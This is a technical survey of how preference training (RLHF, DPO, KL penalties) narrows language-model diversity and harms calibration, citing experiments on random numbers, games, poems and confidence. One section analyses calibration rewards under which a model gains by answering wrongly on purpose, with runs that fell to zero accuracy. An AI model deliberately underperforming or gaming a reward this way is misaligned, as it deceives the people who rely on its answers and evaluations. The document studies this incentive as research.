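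An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues comes close to directly testing the flat-reward prediction. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. Across a range of penalty strengths and seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which was more probable under the base model.

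If the base model strongly favoured 1, the target would explain part of this. It can't explain the runs that settled on 2, because with equal rewards the optimum never makes 2 more probable than 1. The rewards were equal by design and the model trained on this same prompt, so something in the training process must have moved those runs away from the target.

GX-Chen and colleagues then changed the target with a method called MARA. It raises the reward of each good answer by just enough to cancel its lower reference probability, so that all answers above a chosen quality threshold are equally probable at the optimum. In many of the MARA runs, the model gave 1 and 2 about equally often. This shows that the model could produce a mix of the two, and that changing the target can change the outcome.

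The benefit was less clear on open-ended questions, where a reward model scored the answers of Qwen3-1.7B. The base model gave about 4.0 distinct kinds of answer in ten attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning left this at 3.9 or 4.0, while the two versions of MARA reached 4.1 and 4.6, with standard errors of about 0.25. Every trained version, including MARA, scored lower than the base model on a separate measure of variety in meaning.

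Other methods change the target differently. *SAGE* reshapes the reference distribution, on the grounds that a penalty for departing from the original reinforces the strategies that already dominate. When the right distribution is known, as with a fair die, *MaD-RL* (2026) provides rewards for matching it directly.

### Forward and reverse KL

The standard penalty, the reverse KL, averages the log-ratio over answers from the tuned model. The forward KL averages over answers from the reference model. A common explanation for lost diversity is that the penalty uses the reverse KL. The usual illustration fits a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. Minimizing the reverse KL places the curve over one peak, while minimizing the forward KL stretches it across both.

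*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies this explanation to reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which often makes a model better at solving problems in one attempt but no better, or even worse, when it has many. In the paper's experiments, training with the reverse KL led to a single style of solution, while the forward KL led to several. The paper's methods based on the forward KL and a related divergence also beat GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, on mathematics and database queries, with both one attempt and many.

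GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the bell-curve picture depends on using a curve that can have only one peak. A language model can represent many peaks, so what matters is the shape of the target. Changing the direction of the penalty changes the target to

$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)},$$

where Λ is a number larger than the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Answers with equal rewards again keep their reference ratios, so a forward penalty doesn't help a rare correct answer catch up with a common one. For unequal rewards, we can return to the random-number example, with a reference probability of 0.15 for 7 and an advantage of 0.2. The table gives the probability of 7 at the optimum.

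| β | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 62% |
| 0.05 | 91% | 80% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | 96% |
| 0.001 | over 99.99% | 99.6% |

At β = 0.1, the forward penalty gives the narrower distribution. At lower β, it leaves more probability on the other numbers because their share shrinks roughly in proportion to β instead of exponentially. This advantage does not prevent collapse at the weak penalties developers often use.

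The gains that Li, Zhou and colleagues report may have other causes, because their method changes more than the direction of the KL. It first sorts the training problems by how reliably the reference model solves them. On problems that the reference model nearly always solves, it drops the reward and trains the model to keep producing the reference model's correct solutions. On harder problems, it drops the penalty. Rehearsing stored solutions could preserve variety much as further SFT on them would.

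*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) also reports better results with the forward KL. But it measures divergence from a distribution built from the current model to protect unusual tokens, so the result is only weak evidence about penalties for diverging from the reference model.

The bell-curve example still applies when a model can't represent its target. Maximizing the standard objective minimizes the reverse KL from π*, and Dymetman argues that with right-or-wrong rewards this leads to collapse in practice. As β approaches zero, π* approaches the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out, which is as varied as one could reasonably ask for. But a real model that keeps all that variety will usually give some wrong answers too, and with a low β the objective penalizes wrong answers heavily relative to lost variety.

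Dymetman illustrates this with five possible outputs, three of them correct. One distribution stays close to the filtered reference model and is correct 93% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single output and is correct 98% of the time. Calculating the objective from these figures shows that the concentrated distribution scores higher when β is below about 0.06.

So the disagreement is partly about whether language models can represent the target. They clearly can when the choice is between 1 and 2. A target made up of every correct proof the reference model might write is much harder to represent, because the trained model would have to avoid all the incorrect ones.

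The direction of the penalty also affects how to interpret an implicit reward. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) proves that any optimum under a forward penalty is also the optimum under a reverse penalty for a different reward, which ranks the answers in the same order but with different gaps between them. You therefore can't tell from the output distribution alone which penalty the developers used. If they used a forward penalty at β = 0.05 in the random-number example, the DPO formula would give 7 an advantage of 0.155 instead of 0.2. Such errors may occur in practice. GX-Chen and colleagues note that some algorithms, including GRPO, may have estimated the forward KL by accident.

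### When DPO shares the same optimum

DPO and training with a separate reward model both aim at π*. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) analyzes when they reach it, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimization. Both methods reach π* if the reward model can represent the graders' true reward and the language model can represent π*. If only the language model can't represent its target, using a reward model does at least as well as DPO, because it learns the correct reward and can find the best distribution the language model can represent. If only the reward model can't represent its target, DPO does at least as well, because it doesn't depend on the faulty reward model. If neither model can represent its target, either method can do better.

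With limited data, DPO and reward modelling can give different results even if both models are adequate. Shi and colleagues construct a task with d features, of which only k affect the reward. After n comparisons, DPO's error is at least of order d/n, while a reward model fitted on the assumption that few features matter can reduce its error to roughly (k log d)/n. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, the second figure is about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants. Some of DPO's extra error could involve features that graders ignored, where it would look like an off-target side effect.

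*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) claims instead that the two methods have equivalent objectives only if π* makes the preferred answer in each comparison more probable than the rejected one. This condition can fail when the reference model strongly favours the rejected answer. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected answer 20 times as probable as the preferred one. At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.2 multiplies the preferred answer's relative odds by 7.4, so the rejected answer is still 2.7 times as probable in π*.

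This condition conflicts with Shi and colleagues' result, which doesn't require it, and the algebra supports their result. The DPO derivation uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, and the formula for that difference holds whichever answer is more probable under π*. If graders choose according to the Bradley–Terry model and there are enough comparisons, the DPO loss is lowest at π*, where the rejected answer remains 2.7 times as probable as the preferred one. Yang and colleagues do show that a falling DPO loss doesn't guarantee that a model now gives the preferred answers higher probability than the rejected ones.

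In practice, training can also depart from the ideal because real datasets often contain only one label for each pair of answers. Suppose graders are indifferent between 4 and 7, and the one who labels the pair chooses 7. The DPO loss on that pair keeps falling as the model favors 7 more strongly over 4. Many labels on the same pair would balance out, but a single label pushes the answers apart even though their true rewards are equal. Yang and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work in which DPO's implicit rewards grow without limit and even preferred answers can end up with almost no probability.

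A reward model can also learn from an accidental label. But the reinforcement learning that follows applies its KL penalty to whatever answers the model samples, whereas the DPO loss includes only the two answers in each recorded comparison. So if a model's random numbers change after DPO, that is weaker evidence that the reward favoured particular numbers than the same change after reinforcement learning would be, unless the comparisons included those numbers many times.

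## Using calibration to test which loss was minimized

The formula for π* gives the policy that preference optimization would produce if training were perfect. Pretraining and SFT minimize next-token loss, and a model that minimizes it well should be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues worked out when this holds for whole answers as well as for single tokens. So if a model is calibrated before a training stage and overconfident after it, that stage probably minimized something other than next-token loss.

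### Why the next-token loss leads to calibration

Suppose that on a set of questions a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, counting all wordings of the same answer together, but this answer is right for only 60% of the questions. Multiplying the probability of every wording of that answer by 0.64, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one, would lower the model's confidence to 60% and reduce its average loss by about 0.023 per question.

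The same trick works for any gap between confidence and accuracy. Let c be the model's confidence on a set of questions, a its accuracy, and e^τ the factor applied to the favourite answer. (This is an exponential tilt, like the factor e^{r/β} in the formula for π*.) The average loss changes by

$$\Delta L(\tau)=\log\big(1-c+c\,e^{\tau}\big)-a\,\tau.$$

The first term comes from rescaling, and the second from the changed probability of the favourite answer, which matters only when that answer is correct. At τ = 0 the slope is c − a, so an overconfident model can lower its loss with a slightly negative τ, and an underconfident one with a slightly positive τ. If c equals a, the slope is zero, and because the curve is convex, no other τ gives a lower loss.

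Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly confidence-calibrated for a given grouping of answers if and only if no reweighting of this kind, with τ depending only on the model's confidence, lowers its expected loss. The theorem holds for any way of grouping answers and, in its general form, for any proper loss. An approximate version also holds, in which a model is close to calibrated exactly when these reweightings could lower its loss only slightly.

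The theorem doesn't guarantee that training finds the improvements. For that, Nakkiran and colleagues also assume that pretraining makes every easy improvement, and they need the reweighting to be easy for a model that writes one token at a time. They support both steps with partial proofs. To cut its confidence from 70% to 60%, the model has to adjust the probabilities of its first token, so it must already have some estimate of how likely it is to reach each answer. They prove that if a model can compute this probability at every point in its answer, a small addition to the network is enough to do the reweighting. The model only needs to predict what it will answer, even if that answer is wrong.

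They draw three predictions from this:

- Base models should be calibrated over the meanings of their answers when they answer directly.
- Training with a different kind of loss, such as reinforcement learning or DPO, can break this calibration.
- Reasoning before answering can also break it, because a model usually can't tell at the start of a long calculation what result it will reach.

### Testing the predictions

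Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on four model families, ranging from half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions, and asked for answers as a single word or phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning. To measure confidence, they drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1, using a prompt with five worked examples, and grouped the samples by meaning.

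Base models, even those with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated on direct answers, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. When instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, they were usually overconfident.

The third prediction held for mathematics. Base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on grade-school problems. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many of their samples gave a different number. These models had been trained with the same loss as before, so we can't conclude from miscalibration alone that the loss has changed.

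To test the self-prediction condition directly, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to five sizes of the base model Qwen2.5. Each add-on had to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of answers the model would give. The model tended to be well calibrated where this was easy to learn. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so an investigator can use it to predict where a base model should be well calibrated.

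A comparison of Mistral-7B with its SFT and DPO versions from the Zephyr project comes closest to testing the loss itself. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were better calibrated. The theory predicts this, since only DPO departs from a proper loss. But the DPO stage also used new data, which could also explain the difference, and the comparison covers only one training lineage.

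### What a reward for correct answers does to confidence

Suppose a model can't tell apart a set of questions that share the same two possible answers. The first answer is right for 70% of the questions and the second for the other 30%. A calibrated model gives the first answer 70% of the time. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, its average reward is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Always giving the first answer earns an average of 0.70, so without a KL penalty the best policy gives that answer with 100% confidence.

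A penalty with β = 0.1 changes this little. The expected rewards of the two answers differ by 0.4, which multiplies the odds of the first answer by e^(0.4/0.1) = e⁴ ≈ 54.6. Its probability rises from 70% to 99.2%, although that answer is still right only 70% of the time. The average next-token loss on the correct answers rises from 0.61 to 1.46.

This overconfidence arises even though no grader in the example dislikes uncertainty and the reward makes no mistakes.

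The table repeats the calculation for other levels of confidence, and then samples the trained model at temperature 5.

| Confidence and accuracy before training | Confidence after training | Confidence after training, at temperature 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 91.7% | 61.8% |
| 70% | 99.2% | 72.5% |
| 90% | 99.996% | 88.5% |

A single temperature corrects most of the miscalibration at all three levels. Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) reported a similar result. An RLHF model looked badly miscalibrated on multiple-choice questions, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that expected calibration error on a set of multiple-choice questions rose from 0.007 for the base model to 0.074 after post-training. Both results are consistent with the table, but neither separates the effect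 of preference optimization from that of the SFT that came before it.

### Results that seem to disagree

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, separated the effects of fine-tuning and PPO, and found the opposite of the Zephyr result. Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on example answers for three epochs made its calibration worse, but three epochs of PPO after that did not worsen it further.

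A proper loss is evidently not enough to protect calibration. The theorem concerns the expected loss on the test questions, and a model trained for several epochs on a small dataset can keep lowering its training loss while its loss on new questions rises. The results suggest that this happened. Calibration worsened with each epoch, and it worsened more with Alpaca, a set of rather uniform answers generated by a GPT model, than with a more varied set written by volunteers. It worsened much less when Zhu and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of extra ones.

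The PPO stage also used LoRA, which may have preserved calibration there too. PPO also started from the Alpaca model, which was already miscalibrated. An experiment with full PPO on a well-calibrated SFT model would be a better test.

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, also found little change. They trained three models with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Averaged over four question sets, the calibration error went from 0.173 to 0.186 for Llama, from 0.259 to 0.258 for Qwen and from 0.201 to 0.206 for Mistral. At least the Llama model appears to have been instruction-tuned beforehand, so it too may already have lost much of its calibration.

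In other cases, calibration error falls after preference training. *Resisting Correction* (Cataneo, 2026) reports a drop from 0.65 for the base Llama-3.2-3B to 0.28 for the instruction-tuned version on grade-school mathematics. The paper doesn't define the confidence measure behind these figures, and the comparison covers all of post-training, not just preference training. Higher accuracy alone could also explain the drop. Two models that always claimed to be 100% certain, and were right 35% and 72% of the time, would have exactly these errors.

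Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) published enough detail in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* to check whether this happens. They asked models to state a confidence from 0 to 10 after each answer. For Llama3-8B, they compared the SFT and PPO models on six datasets, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The PPO model had lower calibration error in nine of the twelve comparisons, although the paper describes PPO as harming calibration.

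If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. On grade-school mathematics with reasoning, the error fell from 0.44 to 0.26 while accuracy rose from 55% to 74%, so average confidence would have risen from 98.5% to 99.6%. This sum rises in all twelve comparisons. PPO seems to have made the model slightly more confident in every comparison, and the error fell mainly because the model got more answers right. Any before-and-after comparison of calibration error should also report accuracy and average confidence.

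### Five measures of confidence

The studies also measure confidence differently. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that every post-training stage examined in OLMo 2, including SFT, gave worse calibration than the base model. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Zephyr comparison, in which SFT harmed calibration much less than DPO did, because *BaseCal* measures confidence as the average probability of all the tokens in the answer, including those that only affect the wording.

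Suppose a model always begins "The capital is", giving each of those three words a probability of 0.98, and then says "Paris" with probability 0.7 or "Lyon" with probability 0.3. If "Paris" is right for 70% of questions like this one, the model is calibrated by Nakkiran and colleagues' definition. The table shows the confidence each measure would give to "Paris".

| Measure | Used by | Confidence |
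|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer letter, in a multiple-choice version | Zhu and colleagues | 70% |
| Share of samples with the most common meaning | Nakkiran and colleagues | 70% |
| Exponential of minus the entropy over meanings | Yu and colleagues | 54% |
| Average token probability | Tan, Yang and colleagues | 91% |
| Number the model states | Leng and colleagues | Whatever it writes |

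This model is 21 points overconfident when confidence is measured by average token probability, but 16 points underconfident when it is measured by entropy. All of the overconfidence comes from the model's predictable phrasing. SFT teaches models to phrase answers consistently, so it can worsen calibration as measured by token probability without changing how often the model says "Paris".

Zhu and colleagues also measured next-token calibration on ordinary text and on the names of people and places in Wikipedia passages. PPO does not train on either task, so a model could stay calibrated on both while becoming overconfident in its answers to users. The best of these measures for testing which loss a training stage minimized are the share of samples with the same meaning for free-form answers and the letter probability for multiple choice, and the theorem applies to both.

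### Stated confidence and the penalty on hedging

When a model writes "I'm 90% sure" or "I think it's Paris", those words are part of its output, so a reward can directly encourage or discourage them. Overconfident wording therefore needs a separate explanation from overconfidence in the probabilities the model assigns.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang et al., 2024) tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project on questions about capital cities, varying only how the response began. The average score was 4.03 for plain openings such as "It's", 0.82 for confident ones such as "I'm certain it's", and −1.86 for hedged ones such as "I think it's". Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings means a grader would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time.

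Real graders had a much weaker preference than the reward model. In the comparison datasets used to train it, hedges appeared in 4.5% of the chosen texts and 5.0% of the rejected ones. Confident phrases were also slightly less common in the chosen texts, at 2.7% against 3.0%. The graders leaned against hedging but did not favour confident phrases. The reward model's gap may be exaggerated, because the model was trained on full answers and not bare openings, but the gap is in the same direction as in the labels.

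The tuned models follow this pattern. Zhou and colleagues found that davinci and text-davinci-002 used hedges more often than confident phrases, and that text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, did the reverse. When they asked nine chat models ordinary multiple-choice questions, only 5% of the answers expressed any confidence or doubt. People in a trivia game relied on answers that expressed neither nearly 90% of the time, as often as on confident ones, so leaving out the hedge has much the same effect on readers as claiming certainty.

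Leng and colleagues found a similar bias with numerical confidence scores. They appended either a high score, from 7 to 10, or a low one, from 0 to 3, to identical answers. Reward models consistently rated the high-confidence version higher, even when graders had rejected the answer. A DPO model's implicit reward had the same bias. Preference datasets rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so the models probably extended a preference learned from other kinds of text.

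The reward depends on hedging, though developers may not have intended it to. When a tuned model stops hedging, the simplest explanation is that training rewarded it for stopping, so the change is poor evidence for a side effect that arose without any reward.

### Putting calibration into the reward

If the reward causes overconfident statements, changing the reward should change them. Leng and colleagues ran PPO twice with the same prompts, some of which asked for a confidence score. One run used the ordinary reward model, and the other used a version fine-tuned to prefer high confidence on answers that graders had chosen and low confidence on answers they had rejected. On commonsense questions without reasoning, Llama3-8B was right about 77% of the time after either run, but its calibration error was 0.22 with the ordinary reward model and 0.12 with the fine-tuned one. Because only the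 reward model differed, this is good evidence that the ordinary reward model's bias caused part of the overconfidence.

Where a program can check the answers, the reward can include a proper score. One such score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence c and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, studied how to combine it with a reward for being right. Let p be the probability that the model's answer is correct. With 1 point for a correct answer minus the Brier score, the expected reward is

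$$p-p(1-c)^2-(1-p)c^2.$$

This is highest when c = p, so honesty maximizes the reward. The maximum is p², which increases with p, so better answers also increase the reward.

The balance between the two parts affects whether a model gains by answering wrongly on purpose. With the Brier score alone, a model that honestly states its chance p of being right gets −p(1−p), which reaches its maximum of zero at both p = 0 and p = 1. The easiest way to reach that maximum is to give an answer that is certainly wrong and state zero confidence. If the Brier score counts double, an honest model gets p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 1/2, so the model does better to fail those questions on purpose and score zero.

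Tan, Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with each of these rewards. The table gives the model's accuracy on questions about sets of passages, each with two passages removed at random.

| Reward | Best expected reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | p | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | p² | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | p(2p − 1) | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
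| Minus the Brier score | −p(1 − p) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

As the formula predicts, doubling the Brier score reduced accuracy most, in relative terms, on the hard questions. The effect varied between datasets, however, from almost no change in accuracy on one set of mathematics problems to a fall to zero on another.

Models trained for correctness alone were the most overconfident, while those trained with the balanced Brier reward were well calibrated on the first set of mathematics problems. The correctness reward doesn't depend on the confidence a model states, so it can't have directly favoured high confidence. The models may already have been overconfident before this training, or the training may have increased their overconfidence indirectly. So models can make overconfident statements whether or not the reward favours them.

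A reward can also act on the sampled answers without requiring the model to state its confidence. Yu and colleagues drew eight answers to each question and rewarded correct ones for agreeing with the rest and wrong ones for disagreeing. Compared with rewarding correctness alone, this lowered the average calibration error from 0.186 to 0.108 for Llama and from 0.258 to 0.111 for Qwen. However, it also lowered Llama's accuracy on the training questions from 31% to 27%.

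### Recovering calibration from the base model

Tan, Yang and colleagues found that much of the lost calibration can be recovered without retraining the tuned model. The tuned model writes an answer, and the base model then computes the probabilities of the answer's tokens. On trivia questions, this reduced the calibration error of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.173 to 0.031, and that of OLMo-2-7B-Instruct from 0.212 to 0.027. On a harder set of search-engine questions, the Llama model's error fell only from 0.453 to 0.246, so the base model's probabilities are not reliable for every answer.

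They also trained a linear map from the tuned model's final-layer activations to those of the base model. With this map, the Llama model's error on the trivia questions was 0.039, almost as low as with the base model itself. The map receives only the tuned model's activations, so those activations must still contain most of the information needed for a calibrated estimate. Post-training had changed how the model turned this information into probabilities.

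In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) recalibrated each tuned model with a single temperature, chosen using the base model's behaviour on unlabelled multiple-choice questions. This cut the calibration error from 10.8% to 2.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 16.7% to 2.4% for Qwen2.5-14B. Choosing the temperature using the correct answers gave 1.5% and 2.3%, so the base model was nearly as good a guide. They also found that tuned models were more confident than their base models even on questions where both gave the same answer. New knowledge that changed the answer can't explain the extra confidence in those cases.

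### From lost calibration to the loss, and from the loss to the reward

When a tuned model is overconfident in its sampled answers, then by the theorem a simple reweighting would lower its next-token loss on those questions. This doesn't show that the training stage used a different loss, because SFT can also produce overconfidence by repeating a small dataset too many times, or by teaching answers that are wrong more often than the test answers are. Even a base model may be miscalibrated on questions about popular misconceptions, as Nakkiran and colleagues point out, because its training text repeats them. Reasoning can also make a model miscalibrated under any loss.

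An investigator can check for each of these. The strongest evidence for a change of loss would come from a model that was calibrated after SFT, could predict its own answers without reasoning, and became overconfident on the same questions during the next stage. The Zephyr comparison is fairly close to this.

Even then, the overconfidence would reveal little about the reward. In the two-answer example, a reward for correctness raised confidence from 70% to 99.2%. Suppose graders instead ignored correctness and rewarded each answer in proportion to the logarithm of its reference probability, which favours the answer the model was already more likely to give. If this reward is scaled to have the same effect as the correctness reward on questions at 60% confidence, it raises 70% to 99.3%. Fifty samples per question would be too few to distinguish the two results, and a temperature adjustment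 would correct the overconfidence in both cases.

Questions about popular misconceptions could help distinguish a reward for correctness from a reward for familiar answers, because the model's most probable answer to them is usually wrong. The first reward should make that answer less probable, while the second should make it even more probable.

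## Measuring randomness and diversity and explaining their loss

Asking a model for a random number can also help distinguish a reward for correct answers from a reward for familiar ones, because no number is more correct than another. If a tuned model keeps giving the same number, a reward for correctness can't be the direct reason.

### Random numbers

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked ten models for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid replies from each. The models were the base version of Llama 3.1 and four tuned versions, each at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Three of the tuned versions are Tülu 3's SFT, DPO and final models. The fourth is Llama-Instruct, which Meta made with its own mix of SFT, DPO and rejection sampling (sampling several answers and training on the best).

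Every tuned version favoured 7, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. West and Potts measured the distance from an even spread with the chi-squared statistic, which squares the gap between each number's observed and expected count, divides by the expected count and adds up the results. The tuned models scored roughly ten times as high as their base models, or more. Of the tuned models, the SFT model came closest to an even spread.

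The base models also chose 7 most often, though by a much smaller margin. People asked for a random number tend to say 7 too, so the base models may have learned this tendency from human text. Any training that makes likely answers even more likely could then produce a strong preference for 7 without rewarding 7 in particular.

The base models received plain text and the tuned models received prompts in their chat templates, so some of the difference may come from the template, as in the experiments by Yun and colleagues. Comparisons among the three Tülu models largely avoid this problem.

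West and Potts also asked for ten random numbers in a single reply. The table gives chi-squared values for how often each number appeared across all the lists, and a lower value means the numbers appeared more evenly.

| Model | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 13.9 | 29.2 |
| Tülu SFT | 52.3 | 21.8 |
| Tülu DPO | 100.8 | 22.9 |
| Full Tülu | 129.1 | 18.3 |
| Llama-Instruct | 115.1 | 43.6 |

At 70B, all three Tülu models beat the base model. But a list can use numbers with equal frequency without being random. A random list of ten numbers from 0 to 10 contains 3.2 repeats on average, and only about one list in 650 contains none. The base models most often produced three repeats, as random lists do, while every tuned model most often produced none. A list of ten different numbers leaves out only one of the eleven possible numbers, so avoiding repeats evens out the frequencies. In Llama-Instruct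 and the two later Tülu models, the choice of number also depended strongly on its position in the list.

More recent models still struggle to choose at random. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave seven models 200 choices between equivalent options, told them to choose randomly and repeated each choice 50 times. On the English text tasks, average entropy ranged from 78% of the maximum for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kimi K2.5's average fell to 18% when the same tasks were in Chinese. There were no base models for comparison, so these figures can't show how much of the problem came from tuning.

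### Games that punish predictability

In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who can predict your next move will beat you. West and Potts had each model play 500 games of ten rounds against a program that read the model's probabilities and countered its most likely move. They also tested a simple hide-and-seek game in which the model chose a hiding place and the program searched the most likely one. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

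| Player | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Full Tülu | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base models scored highest in every column, though they were far from random. SFT and DPO each lowered the score in all four cases. In rock-paper-scissors, DPO lowered it at least twice as much as SFT, while in hide-and-seek SFT lowered it more. The final reinforcement-learning stage changed the scores by about five points or less. The SFT figures include the effect of switching from bare text to a chat template, so the DPO figures are a better estimate of a training stage's effect.

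In rock-paper-scissors, the base models usually gave their most likely move a probability near 0.5. The tuned models were sometimes much more predictable, and the 70B Llama-Instruct was almost completely predictable in some rounds. All the tuned models were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. The base models did not show this pattern consistently.

### Poems, concepts and summaries

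Writing has no equivalent of the uniform distribution, so researchers need other standards for it. West and Potts asked people to compare four-line poems by the 70B base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tülu model. Each model produced five poems on each of four topics. In separate tasks, people judged which of two poems was more original, which was more pleasant and which they preferred.

The base model won on originality for all four topics, but never on pleasantness. On preference, Tülu won twice, and the base model and Llama-Instruct won once each. Preference had an average rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. If ordinary preference data are similar, a reward model would learn to favour pleasant poems and gain little from favouring original ones. The sample is small, but the tuned poems are clearly alike. All five of Llama-Instruct's poems about sleep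 begin with "Softly", and three of its five about coffee share their first line.

A model can also give varied answers without representing varied points of view. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, used an experiment in which each person chose, twice, which of 88 colours they most associated with a word. If one person's two choices differ as much as the choices of two different people, the variety may just be noise. If each person is consistent but people disagree, they probably have different associations with the word.

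Murthy and colleagues used ten open models to simulate individuals, varying either the temperature or the prompt. No model matched the human population's variety on the colour task. The models tuned on human or AI preferences showed about as much variety as their base or instruction-tuned counterparts, or less, except for the Gemma models when temperature was varied. On a second task, with questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin, only a few models without preference tuning reached the human level. Adding unrelated, shuffled text to the prompt increased variety more than describing a persona did.

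The loss also depends on the task. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues found a sharp drop in diversity after RLHF in summaries of Reddit posts, but their initial tests on instruction-following showed no meaningful difference. They suspected that their measures were at fault, because these suit short outputs and the instruction-following answers were long, and RLHF made them longer still. They also used the reward model to pick the best of 16 SFT answers, with no reinforcement learning. Diversity across prompts stayed as high as SFT's, or higher, on their measures of wording and meaning, so the reward model alone doesn't explain the small loss across prompts under RLHF. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the diversity of next-token predictions and the diversity of whole answers differently.

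### Models that are too varied

A tuned model can be less varied than its base model and still be more varied than it should be. To detect this, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares a model's distribution q with a target distribution p, such as the answers people gave to a survey question, using the ratio

$$R=\frac{\sum_y q(y)^2}{\sum_y p(y)^2}.$$

The ratio divides the probability that two independent answers from the model match by the same probability for the target. Suppose the target is a population in which 70% of people answer A and 30% answer B, so two people picked at random agree 58% of the time. A model that always answers A has a ratio of 1.72 and varies too little. A model that gives each answer half the time has a ratio of 0.86 and varies too much. A model that answers A 30% of the time and B 70% of the time has a ratio of 1, even though its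 proportions are the reverse of the target's.

Three of the four instruction-tuned models in the study started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on questions from large social surveys. On programming problems, with a measure that counts similar programs as partial matches, the four models' ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than human programmers. Further fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1, both from above and from below.

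The study also shows how SFT can make a model's answers less varied without any reward. Suppose the target is an even split between two answers, and training on small samples produces a 60/40 model half the time and a 40/60 model the other half. The models are right on average, but two answers from either one match 52% of the time instead of 50%. Random fitting errors therefore reduce variety on average, although a systematic error in the other direction can outweigh them. The study proves that the probability of two answers matching can differ between the target and the model by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model, so a divergence of 0.01 limits the difference to 0.1.

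### A preference for typical text

In examining the text-davinci-002 case, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* noted a lack of strong arguments for why RLHF should narrow a model more than fine-tuning does. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, later proposed one. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so graders may prefer the more typical of two equally good answers. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias, and use a base model's probabilities to measure how typical an answer is:

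$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x).$$

Here r_true is the quality of the answer, α is the strength of the bias and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. Dividing by β and exponentiating turns the middle term into π_ref raised to the power α/β. The optimum multiplies this by π_ref once more, which gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

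When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power affects their relative probabilities. If α is positive, the exponent γ is greater than 1, which makes answers that were already likely more likely.

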